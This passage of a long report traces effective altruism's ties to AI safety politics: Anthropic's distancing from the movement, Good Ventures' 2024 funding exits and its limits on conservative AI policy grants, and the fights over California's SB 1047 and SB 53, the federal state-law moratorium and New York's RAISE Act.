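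Daniela Amodei later used softer words, comparing the relationship with effective altruism to that of people who overlap with a political ideology in some ways "but don't have a political affiliation". She thus acknowledged the shared ideas and denied only membership, much as her brother had done in 2023. Some critics thought the mockery after the Wired article had made the earlier position impossible to maintain, but she has given no reason for the change.

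### Arguments for and against keeping a distance

The defenders first argued that the label exposed proposals to guilt by association. After FTX and the OpenAI crisis, an opponent could dismiss a proposal by linking it to effective altruism, without discussing what it would do. A company lobbying for AI rules therefore had good reason to avoid the label.

They also said that someone at Anthropic could sincerely claim to no longer belong to effective altruism. Many effective altruists considered the company's decision to build advanced AI reckless, and some of its fiercest opponents came from the movement.

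Some defenders objected to the use of a wedding website as evidence. One recruiter for the movement's organisations said several candidates had turned down senior posts because they did not want strangers discussing their private lives online. The critics answered that they were comparing her public statements with her earlier ones, and that people developing such a powerful technology should expect closer scrutiny.

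One argument against organizations distancing themselves from effective altruism is that their links to it were easy to find. Denying the links gave reporters a contradiction to write about, which they would not have had if the organizations had answered plainly, for example by saying that many employees shared the movement's principles.

Critics also said that avoiding the label harmed those who kept it. Anthropic had drawn staff, early investors and ideas from the movement. If everyone who benefits in this way stays silent, each protects their own reputation, but the public hears mainly about members such as Bankman-Fried, which makes it harder for those who keep the label to recruit and raise money.

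Conflicts of interest are another reason for openness, separate from the movement's image. Effective altruists hoped that Anthropic's employees would give billions of dollars to their causes, so groups expecting some of that money had a financial interest in the company's success. An official weighing their advice on AI law would want to know this. In 2023, ethics specialists made a similar point about Open Philanthropy and the congressional fellows.

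Later events are evidence against the idea that distance from effective altruism would protect Anthropic. In February 2026, spiked's hostile article about Askell, *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (2026), described the movement's influence on AI as "previously kept well hidden". That September, as federal officials began to attack effective altruism by name, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". In November, Shultz used the wedding website and the Wired interview to argue that the Amodeis were "full of it". Both spiked and Shultz made the apparent concealment part of their criticism.

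Being open about its ties to effective altruism might not have spared Anthropic either. The company was rich and prominent, and opponents could attack its positions on AI risk without mentioning the movement. Keeping a distance from the movement may have worked better for small groups with fewer visible ties. If an office agreed to a meeting because its staff never thought to ask about effective altruism, there would be no record of that reason.

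The evidence on shared harm is also mixed. The reluctant partners of EA Netherlands fit the argument, and in 2023 West reported that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building. But a few others had deliberately increased their giving to make up for the loss of FTX, and fundraising for particular causes seemed almost unaffected. The movement could also recover. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Robinson said that it was "on an up right now" after several difficult years, citing attendance at its New York conference that October. He has an interest in saying so, but he had also taken the opposite course from Anthropic's leaders, treating the new scrutiny as a chance to explain the movement's ideas because "people are curious to learn about us now".

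## Good Ventures narrows its giving and limits conservative grants, 2024–2025

In June 2024, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, withdrew from several effective altruism projects. That November, two weeks after Republicans won the White House and Congress, an Open Philanthropy official confirmed that the foundation was also declining to fund some AI policy work on the political right.

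### The June 2024 announcement

Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", or narrower subjects within its focus areas. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Based on what it paid out in 2023, 5% would be about $29 million. By default, it would also take on no new causes in the near term. The foundation still planned to increase its total giving through Open Philanthropy, and it had already told the grantees who would lose funding.

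Good Ventures said it was narrowing its giving because rapid growth had "stretched us too thin". Its founders wanted to give fast enough to use up their fortune. The foundation had granted just over $1.7 billion by August 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry *Good Ventures*, and it paid out a third of that amount in 2023 alone. Each new subject took up its leaders' time, and they now wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more strongly. The foundation said the cuts did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. It accepted that it was very likely passing up good opportunities and hoped other donors would take them.

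Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the announcement on the EA Forum on 14 June and apologised to the grantees. His staff would now set a higher bar for any proposal that would take up much of Good Ventures' attention. In a reply to readers, he called the exits "a GV rather than OP decision". Good Ventures had for years funded nearly everything that Open Philanthropy formally recommended, so this was an unusually public difference between the two.

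### Which exits are known

Neither organisation published a list of the sub-causes with the announcement. Readers asked for one, partly because other donors could not fill gaps they did not know about, and then tried to assemble their own. Statements by grantees and by Berger support some of the entries:

- **Insects, shrimp and wild animals:** Rethink Priorities lost support for this research, which had paid for much of its work over the previous 18 months. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain the insect programme through 2026.
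- **Digital minds:** This is research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Berger said that his staff had wanted to explore it and that Good Ventures did not plan to pay for it.
- **The rationalist community:** This is the circle around the forum LessWrong. Habryka, the head of Lightcone, said that Open Philanthropy had cut his group off.
- **Gene editing:** One reader included it on a list of exits but was unsure how far the exit went.

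Berger said some of the exits were on the AI side but did not name them. He also said the farm animal budget would stay the same, with the money moving to other work on farm animals.

Habryka objected to the word "sub-causes". He argued that a foundation that leaves a subject can still fund a group's work on other subjects, but Good Ventures, he said, was refusing whole organisations because of their associations. He called this a blacklist. Moskovitz replied that "broad strokes" had been necessary in practice because he could not get to know everyone in the community and had often disliked the results of earlier grants. He added that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement.

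### Moskovitz on the costs of giving

Moskovitz explained his thinking at length in the comments under Berger's post. He later deleted his forum account, so the thread now shows them as anonymous. An earlier copy of his profile preserves many of the comments under his name, and another user quoted several more as his during the discussion.

He mainly argued that money was no longer the scarce resource. He said every grant also used up energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital". Many readers took this to mean he was protecting his reputation. He replied that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, and eventually complained that people kept ignoring everything else he had said.

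Moskovitz gave an example of a burden he was prepared to bear and another of one he was not. The first was "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work". He called that work a "stressful side hustle" that was arguably not part of effective altruism. It dated back to at least 2016, when he pledged $20 million to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats defeat Donald Trump and other Republicans, which would have made him the third-largest donor of that election cycle, as Fortune (2016) reported. He did not say in 2024 whose retribution he feared, but Trump was running again.

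The second example was insect welfare. After long thought, he was still not convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to let a donor who cared strongly about it take over. The sums were small, but the number of such areas was growing. When he and Tuna cut back, they looked for areas with "low conviction + highest pain potential".

The remark about retribution shows that Moskovitz was worried about political attacks five months before the election. It does not show that this worry caused the cuts, since he cited retribution as an example of a burden worth carrying. Some of the hostility he wanted to escape came from effective altruists. He declined to give details of particular decisions because they would expose him to more criticism, and he later explained that he meant criticism from that group.

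He also objected on principle to some of what his money had paid for, and he did not want to discover again that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He thought the rationalists' habit of judging an idea separately from its associations made room for fringe opinions, even at other people's events. "I can control whether I fuel it," he wrote. Some readers concluded that he was refusing to support views he considered immoral, and that his critics had wrongly reduced this to public relations. The moral and reputational motives are hard to separate, because a donor who finds a speaker repugnant will also dislike being blamed for him.

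Other readers found the explanation about limited attention unconvincing. One asked why research on digital minds would take up more attention than technical AI safety, and suspected that the explanation was a euphemism for the donors' lack of interest. An anonymous commenter, writing as one of the donors, replied that the subject could damage the rest of the AI work by making its supporters seem afraid of a conscious machine, as in the *Terminator* films. Habryka answered that a movement trying to control digital minds ought to ask whether they matter morally.

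### The risk of relying on one funder

Drawing a wider lesson from the exits, Berger wrote that such heavy reliance on one funder was a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophic risks, which include advanced AI and pandemics. He expected a field with more donors to be more stable, because its groups would lose less if one donor changed course and the largest donor, with less to defend, would have less reason to withdraw.

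In the June decision, grantees lost their funding for reasons that the foundation said were unrelated to the quality of their work. Moskovitz said people blamed him even for things he had not done. He attributed his power over Open Philanthropy to the lack of other donors, since he did not control its board, and he offered to leave the board or enlarge it. He recalled that when FTX appeared, the field seemed to be gaining a range of funders, and that after FTX collapsed he became "quite fixated" on the lack of other donors again.

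Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had helped create the problem. He said it had discouraged his work on Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and refused to fund Lightspeed Grants, a system he was building to help new donors give money away. Another reader was surprised by the complaint, because Tallinn already gave independently and a subsidy from Open Philanthropy would not have made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Habryka replied that he had built Lightspeed for donors other than Tallinn. Moskovitz said he was sorry about the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility".

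One proposed remedy was for Good Ventures to endow an independent body with a single large gift, after which it could truthfully say that it no longer controlled the grants. Moskovitz had suggested this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. As an example, he said many people in San Francisco reviled him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. According to Moskovitz, he had not even voted for Boudin, and the only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin. He still stood by this argument in March 2025, when he recommended it to readers of *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, a discussion of how far Open Philanthropy should answer to the movement. Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation, but wanted one because it would give applicants a second place to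 seek funding.

More donors would also bring a risk. One commenter pointed out that a dominant funder can block funding for projects likely to embarrass everyone else, but nobody can do so once there are many funders. FTX had paid for some of the projects that later made the movement look bad. The commenter wanted both better public relations and more donors, but doubted that the movement would get both. Moskovitz answered that spreading grants across funders reduced some of the risks some of the time.

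Readers and staff also disagreed about how big a change the June decision was. Habryka said Open Philanthropy could no longer make a significant share of its most valuable grants, and called this a huge shift. Berger accepted that the constraint was "non-trivial" but said "huge" was a matter of judgement.

### The dispute over conservative grants

The June announcement did not mention party politics. Later in 2024, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that, from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz's role in the Democratic Party. He said he was partly speculating but was confident of the broad trend. He also had a stake in the matter because Lightcone had lost its funding.

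He worried most about the effect on other groups. An AI policy organisation that depended on Open Philanthropy might lose everything if it became associated with the right, so it would avoid conservatives even if nobody told it to. With so much money behind this incentive, AI safety could become a Democratic cause. Another critic added that many of the "bipartisan" projects Open Philanthropy supported leaned left, and suggested checking what share of a group's staff were Republicans.

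One leader in the movement replied simply, "This is false." Others looked for counterexamples and found these:

- Open Philanthropy had made three grants for immigration policy to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots.
- In 2021 it had supported a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC.
- It had also funded a think tank that worked with conservative politicians in Norway, which Habryka dismissed because his complaint was about American politics.

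The 2021 grant shows that Open Philanthropy had no permanent ban on American conservatives. But it came three years before Good Ventures narrowed its giving, and none of the three examples concerned AI. Habryka then had an AI model search Open Philanthropy's list of 2024 grants for right-leaning recipients, and concluded that there were no public counterexamples. This was a weak test, as he partly acknowledged, because less than a year had passed since the change and the list might have contained few such grants anyway.

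Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, gave the most informative reply. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), which he began on 14 November, he wrote that nearly all the American work his organisation funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan, but that most people in AI policy were personally left of center and had more contacts on that side. He therefore called work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected", and said that his team regularly recommended right-of-center proposals to several funders.

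A reader named Jason noticed that Muehlhauser had not said whether Good Ventures was one of those funders. Jason did not object to donors following their own values, but he argued that a foundation so important to the field should be open about what it would not support, because people were choosing careers and other donors were choosing grants based on what they expected it to do.

On 19 November Muehlhauser answered that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He wrote that the boundaries were fuzzy and might change, but were far from the total refusal Habryka had described. He said Good Ventures was still funding plenty of work that engaged Republicans, including the Horizon fellows in Congress, and he expected its grantees to do more of it now that Republicans were about to control the White House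 and both chambers. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant, and he did not reply.

Muehlhauser also thought the limits should make little difference to anyone's plans. Other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-of-center work on severe AI risks. His team had searched for years and found only a few proposals that it thought would reduce those risks enough to deserve funding. He urged anyone who wanted to start a right-of-center group working on these risks to apply.

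Habryka disputed that good proposals were scarcer than money. He argued that Good Ventures had partly caused the shortage because its limits discouraged founders. He also argued that Open Philanthropy's earlier choices had left its staff out of touch with most of the people who could do the work. He knew of one or two right-of-center projects that had found funding with Open Philanthropy slightly involved, and thought its involvement had done more harm than good. Muehlhauser guessed that his colleagues had judged those projects weak, and said they deserved credit for turning down a weak proposal despite its politics.

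Both accounts can be true. A funder may have more money than good applications because few capable people want the job, or because capable people expect a refusal and do something else. An outsider could distinguish these explanations only by knowing who had considered applying and why unsuccessful applicants had failed, and Open Philanthropy published neither. Muehlhauser's admission does show that Good Ventures restricted funding for conservative AI advocacy, that the restriction was narrower than Habryka first claimed, and that most founders had no way of knowing where the limit lay.

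### Good Ventures' share of the money

The limit would matter less if other donors could easily replace Good Ventures. Habryka thought they could not, because the foundation supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks, and in the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money.

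As an example, Muehlhauser linked to a project with several donors, and Habryka worked through the numbers. Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. By his estimate, other donors were putting about $20 million a year into the project for four years. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, because other people had helped to bring the donors in and some of them might have given anyway. If other donors give *x* million dollars a year because of Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures' share of the total is 600 / (600 + *x*):

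| Assumption | Other donors' giving per year | Good Ventures' share |
|---|---|---|
| One such project, half credited to Open Philanthropy | $10M | 98% |
| One such project, fully credited | $20M | 97% |
| Three such projects, half credited | $30M | 95% |
| Amount needed to bring the share down to 90% | $67M | 90% |

Habryka's estimate therefore holds as long as the other donors' total stays below about $32 million. The "tens of millions" that Muehlhauser mentioned could exceed that even without counting donations to global health or animal welfare, but only if the donors would not have given most of it anyway. No one published the figures needed to check this.

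Muehlhauser's denial is more plausible for AI policy alone, because Good Ventures gave far less than $600 million in that field. It probably gave roughly $170 million to all its longtermist causes in 2023, and if other donors added $20 million, they would already account for more than 10% of the combined total. Habryka conceded that the foundation's share might be "substantially lower" in AI policy, which he knew less about. He offered to bet that the share was above 90% for Open Philanthropy as a whole, and Muehlhauser then ended the discussion.

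A conservative founder cared more about whether any other donor would fund the group than about these percentages. Habryka guessed that most proposals Good Ventures turned away never found another funder, though he would not have been very surprised to learn that 60% did. Muehlhauser said that each of the other donors declined most of his team's recommendations, but that the recommended groups often got funded in the end. Both can be true if a proposal goes to several donors and needs only one to accept it. A group that Good Ventures would not fund then had to satisfy donors whose preferences were even harder to learn than Moskovitz's. Muehlhauser said most of these donors were also less flexible.

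### The October 2025 update

On 1 October 2025 Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, posted an update in the forum thread where he had shared the original announcement. He wrote that Good Ventures was now open to "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy" and would consider them case by case. It would also support work on digital minds, which he had given in June 2024 as an example of a subject it would not fund, and would consider some research on the long-run future.

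Berger gave no reason for the change, and Good Ventures published no explanation. It may have been a response to Republican control of the federal government, which began in January, because a safety group without conservative contacts had little chance of influencing that government. Muehlhauser had said the previous November that the limits might shift. But the foundation also reopened digital minds as a funding area at the same time, and that subject had no obvious appeal to Republicans, so a general loosening of the 2024 restrictions fits the evidence at least as well.

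The growth of other donors may also have helped. Moskovitz had wanted them to share the burden of controversial grants, and between the two announcements Berger wrote that it was "increasingly incorrect" to think of Open Philanthropy as a single funder. In October he used the same point to play down the news, writing that he did not consider the change a "huge update" because Open Philanthropy expected to find money for the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

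His phrase "a wider range" implies that the foundation had already been willing to consider some right-of-center proposals, as Muehlhauser had maintained. Berger did not say which kinds it had previously refused or would still refuse. He hoped to offer clearer guidance later, but until then a conservative group had to apply to find out whether the foundation would consider its proposal.

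## From Washington to the state capitols, 2024–2025

Some safety groups began working in state legislatures a year before Republicans took control of Washington in January 2025. Their first large campaign was in California, where they came close to winning the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. The federal turn against safety regulation then gave them another reason to continue working in the states.

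### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can "sponsor" a bill, which means that they help the legislator develop and promote it. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* names three sponsors:

- **Center for AI Safety Action Fund:** This is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The centre set it up partly because Wiener had contacted its staff, according to Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication.
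- **Encode Justice:** This youth group, later called Encode, campaigns for rules on AI.
- **Economic Security California Action:** This is a progressive group from outside the AI safety movement. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account by supporters of the bill, credits it with the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a biological or similar weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks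 or from an AI acting with little human oversight. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit. The state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the rules.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said most companies already tested their models because of Biden's 2023 executive order. SB 1047 would make testing a legal duty that a later president could not rescind. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) also reports that opponents found the bill's wording vague and feared that developers would be liable for what customers did with modified models. Many preferred rules for particular uses of AI. The critics included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Two equally prominent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton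 and Yoshua Bengio, supported the bill.

Opponents also used the sponsors' funding against them. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded "EA just doing EA things" to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism, some of them funded by Tallinn. Pirate Wires reported that the Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling tools that developers might use to comply with the bill. In Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Hendrycks and his centre had drafted the bill "in all but name".

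The complaint about Gray Swan had some merit, because a law requiring audits could have brought the company customers. Hendrycks then gave up about $20 million in equity, according to Astral Codex Ten. The argument about donors was weaker, because their money helps explain how the groups could afford to work on the bill but doesn't show whether the bill was good. Many of the bill's opponents also had money at stake. Some critics feared that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, endorsed it, and Anthropic came to favour it after amendments.

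Both chambers passed the bill by about three to one in late August. In a poll whose wording the two sides had agreed on, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%. But eight members of Congress had urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it (Fortune, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*.

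Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied that he would have welcomed this advice while there was still time to change the bill.

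Newsom's veto message did not mention effective altruism or the sponsors' donors, so it is not evidence that the attack on the sponsors' funding defeated the bill. Supporters blamed lobbying by wealthy technology investors, some of whom had donated to the governor. That is plausible, but the evidence consists of anonymous accounts and information about who had access to him.

### The federal changes of 2025

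Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda he cancelled together. In the introduction he complained about diversity programmes, border and climate policy, and the burden of regulation on business. He gave no reason specific to AI, so the document does not show that he was reacting to safety groups or their donors. But the revocation ended the reporting rules RAND staff had reportedly helped to draft and confirmed Hendrycks' warning less than four months after Newsom's veto.

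In June the administration also turned the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested advanced models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the change, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", much as Cruz had done the year before. The centre would still test AI for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, through voluntary agreements with companies. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

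The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the news. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its spokesman, MacKenzie, described the change as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. This was fair as a description of the testing work, but it left out the centre's new role in opposing foreign regulation.

### The moratorium on state laws

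By then Congress was considering barring states from regulating AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had proposed a moratorium in 2024. House Republicans added a ten-year version to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, but not those imposing criminal penalties.

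The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, so one member switching to no would have defeated it. Some members had not noticed the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, wrote on 3 June that she would have voted no if she had known about it.

Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions unrelated to the budget. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian allowed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The condition was meant to apply to a new $500 million fund, but the change backfired when opponents warned that states could lose their share of the entire $42 billion broadband programme, as Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported.

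Many Republicans in state government objected to the moratorium. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported Trump's bill but could not accept losing their power to protect citizens. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the moratorium would undo a child protection law her legislature had just passed. About 40 state attorneys general from both parties also opposed it. Republican US senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled.

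Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been the moratorium's loudest critic in her party. In the last weekend of June, she agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years. States could still have protected artists' voices and children online, provided their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Opponents argued that this condition was a loophole that could defeat the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

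The compromise collapsed on Monday 30 June. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes how Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, persuaded the podcaster Steve Bannon to campaign against it that day. Davis said that 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also asked Trump's staff to keep the president from publicly endorsing the compromise, and Trump stayed silent. That evening Blackburn withdrew her support and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed removing the moratorium altogether. Her office later denied that Bannon had changed her mind.

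The Senate adopted their amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July; only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted against it. The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium. By Nguyen's count, the amendment had only 50 votes, one short of a majority, until the Republican Susan Collins joined its supporters. Once it was clear the moratorium would fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, written from the losing side, describes the vote as an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the larger bill.

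### The part played by safety groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which had received a large Good Ventures grant on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, published a report on the preemption proposals in early June. But safety groups were only a small part of the opposition. Demand Progress, a technology policy group, organised more than 140 civil society groups, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* gave most of the credit to conservatives, including the Heritage Foundation, who distrusted large technology companies. Jason Van Beek, head of government affairs at the Future of Life Institute, told Nguyen that events "basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe".

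The moratorium would probably have failed even without the safety groups' opposition. Governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their powers, and children's groups and Bannon's listeners had their own reasons to oppose it. As early as May, The Financial Express' *House Republicans include a 10-year ban on US states regulating AI* described the clause as unlikely to pass the Senate. But the compromise seemed to have enough votes on the final Monday morning, and one or two senators made the difference. A safety group may have helped persuade one of them, though the published accounts credit other people.

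### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The vote also removed a threat to two state bills that safety groups were backing. One was SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most advanced models, and SB 53 followed their June 2025 report. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53. The third sponsor was now the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety bills in state legislatures.

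The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as "much narrower" than SB 1047. The bill requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but does not set a level of safety they must reach. Developers must follow the plans they publish and may not make false statements about them. To answer opponents, Wiener had dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

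The other bill was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, Democrats who worked closely with the Secure AI Project. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 kept SB 1047's central ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after securing changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53.

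| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act (passed, then changed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | $100M training cost | $500M annual revenue for the fullest duties | $100M training cost, then $500M annual revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned | Not banned | Banned, then allowed |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None in the signed version |
| Safety incidents | Report to attorney general | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report within 72 hours |
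| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1M | $10M, then $30M for repeats; cut to $1M and $3M |

According to the law firm Pillsbury, SB 1047's maximum penalty would have started at $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. The safety groups won laws in two important states by giving up most of what had made SB 1047 demanding. They made several of these concessions in response to companies' objections to the bills themselves, and there is no sign that attacks on effective altruism caused them.

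Safety donors also supported this work. Encode had received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Funding became an issue again in autumn 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that their opposition to its restructuring "raised transparency questions about who was funding them", according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

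### The Center for AI Policy and the case for Congress

The Center for AI Policy, which had lobbied Congress since 2023, ran out of money and closed in 2025. In two years its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional aides, and three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it several times, but Open Philanthropy's public list of grants did not include it.

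A former employee said the centre closed partly because it had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lost two members of its founding team after disagreements about direction. The employee also said funders set a very high bar for lobbying groups because they feared that clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan cause or lead to a bad law that would be hard to repeal. The employee at first blamed funders' general dislike of advocacy, but gave more weight to the centre's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders.

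The same employee estimated that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of the money spent on AI safety, or roughly $20 million a year. The estimate is rough because many grants are private. For comparison, clients paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

The centre's executive director had argued that Congress mattered most because no other institution was both powerful enough to overrule the largest companies and able to make decisions that would last through the critical years of AI development. He guessed that the average congressional aide had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Even a good proposal would fail unless someone explained it to aides, and few groups were doing that.

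One argument for working in the states is that they passed laws when Congress did not. California and New York each passed a broad AI safety law in 2025, while Congress had held many hearings without passing one. Blackburn made a similar point about protecting children and copyright when she turned against the moratorium. A state law can also affect companies and legislation elsewhere. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, and Wiener noted that SB 1047 would have applied to any company offering its services to Californians. One state's law can also become a model for another, as SB 53 did when New York brought the RAISE Act close to it. In 2026, safety groups took the state approach to Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee.

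But Congress can preempt all of these laws, and the moratorium nearly restricted them after only a few weeks of Senate debate. States also cannot control AI chip exports or negotiate with other countries. Their laws may push companies to ask Congress for a weaker national standard. Success in the states therefore made it more necessary for the groups to lobby in Washington, if only to defend the laws they had won.

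### Whether money and staff moved to the states

Safety groups rarely publish separate budgets for state and federal work, so the evidence that they moved resources to the states is thin. If they had, their federal lobbying should have fallen as their state work grew. The clearest comparison comes from the Center for AI Safety, which was spending on federal lobbying at an annual rate of about $400,000 in late 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a machine-written page, puts the 2025 total at about $420,000, a figure the site could not verify. If that figure is right, the center's federal lobbying spending hardly changed.

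The groups' priorities also suggest that state work mostly added to federal work rather than replacing it. By 2025 the Action Fund was focused on the security of AI chips, a largely federal subject, and it did not sponsor SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation had built the field's largest advocacy team, based in Washington. The Secure AI Project gave the field a group devoted to state bills. Nathan Calvin had already worked on state law as the Action Fund's lawyer during the campaign for SB 1047, and he continued that work after moving to Encode.

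The Center for AI Policy's closure reduced federal lobbying, but there is no record of its donors sending the money to state campaigns instead. The only clear example of such a shift is a small one, the former employee's plan to donate to the Secure AI Project.

### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption kept trying after the Senate vote. MacKenzie had predicted in July that they would return with a separate bill, according to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025). Trump asked Congress to add preemption to the annual defence bill or pass it separately. Republican leaders left it out of the defence bill in December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions with keeping it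 out.

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. It directed his administration to list the laws it considered harmful so that the attorney general could challenge them, and it threatened to withhold broadband money from the states that had them, according to AP. Cruz had used a similar threat in the moratorium. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration would have to persuade a court to strike down the laws or Congress to override them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

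## Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving and seeks more donors, 2024–2026

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, in a year when some of its grantees were defending state AI laws. It invited other wealthy donors to join Good Ventures in paying for its work. Other donors had already given hundreds of millions of dollars on its advice, but most of that money went to global health. Its AI work still depended heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna.

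### How the name changed

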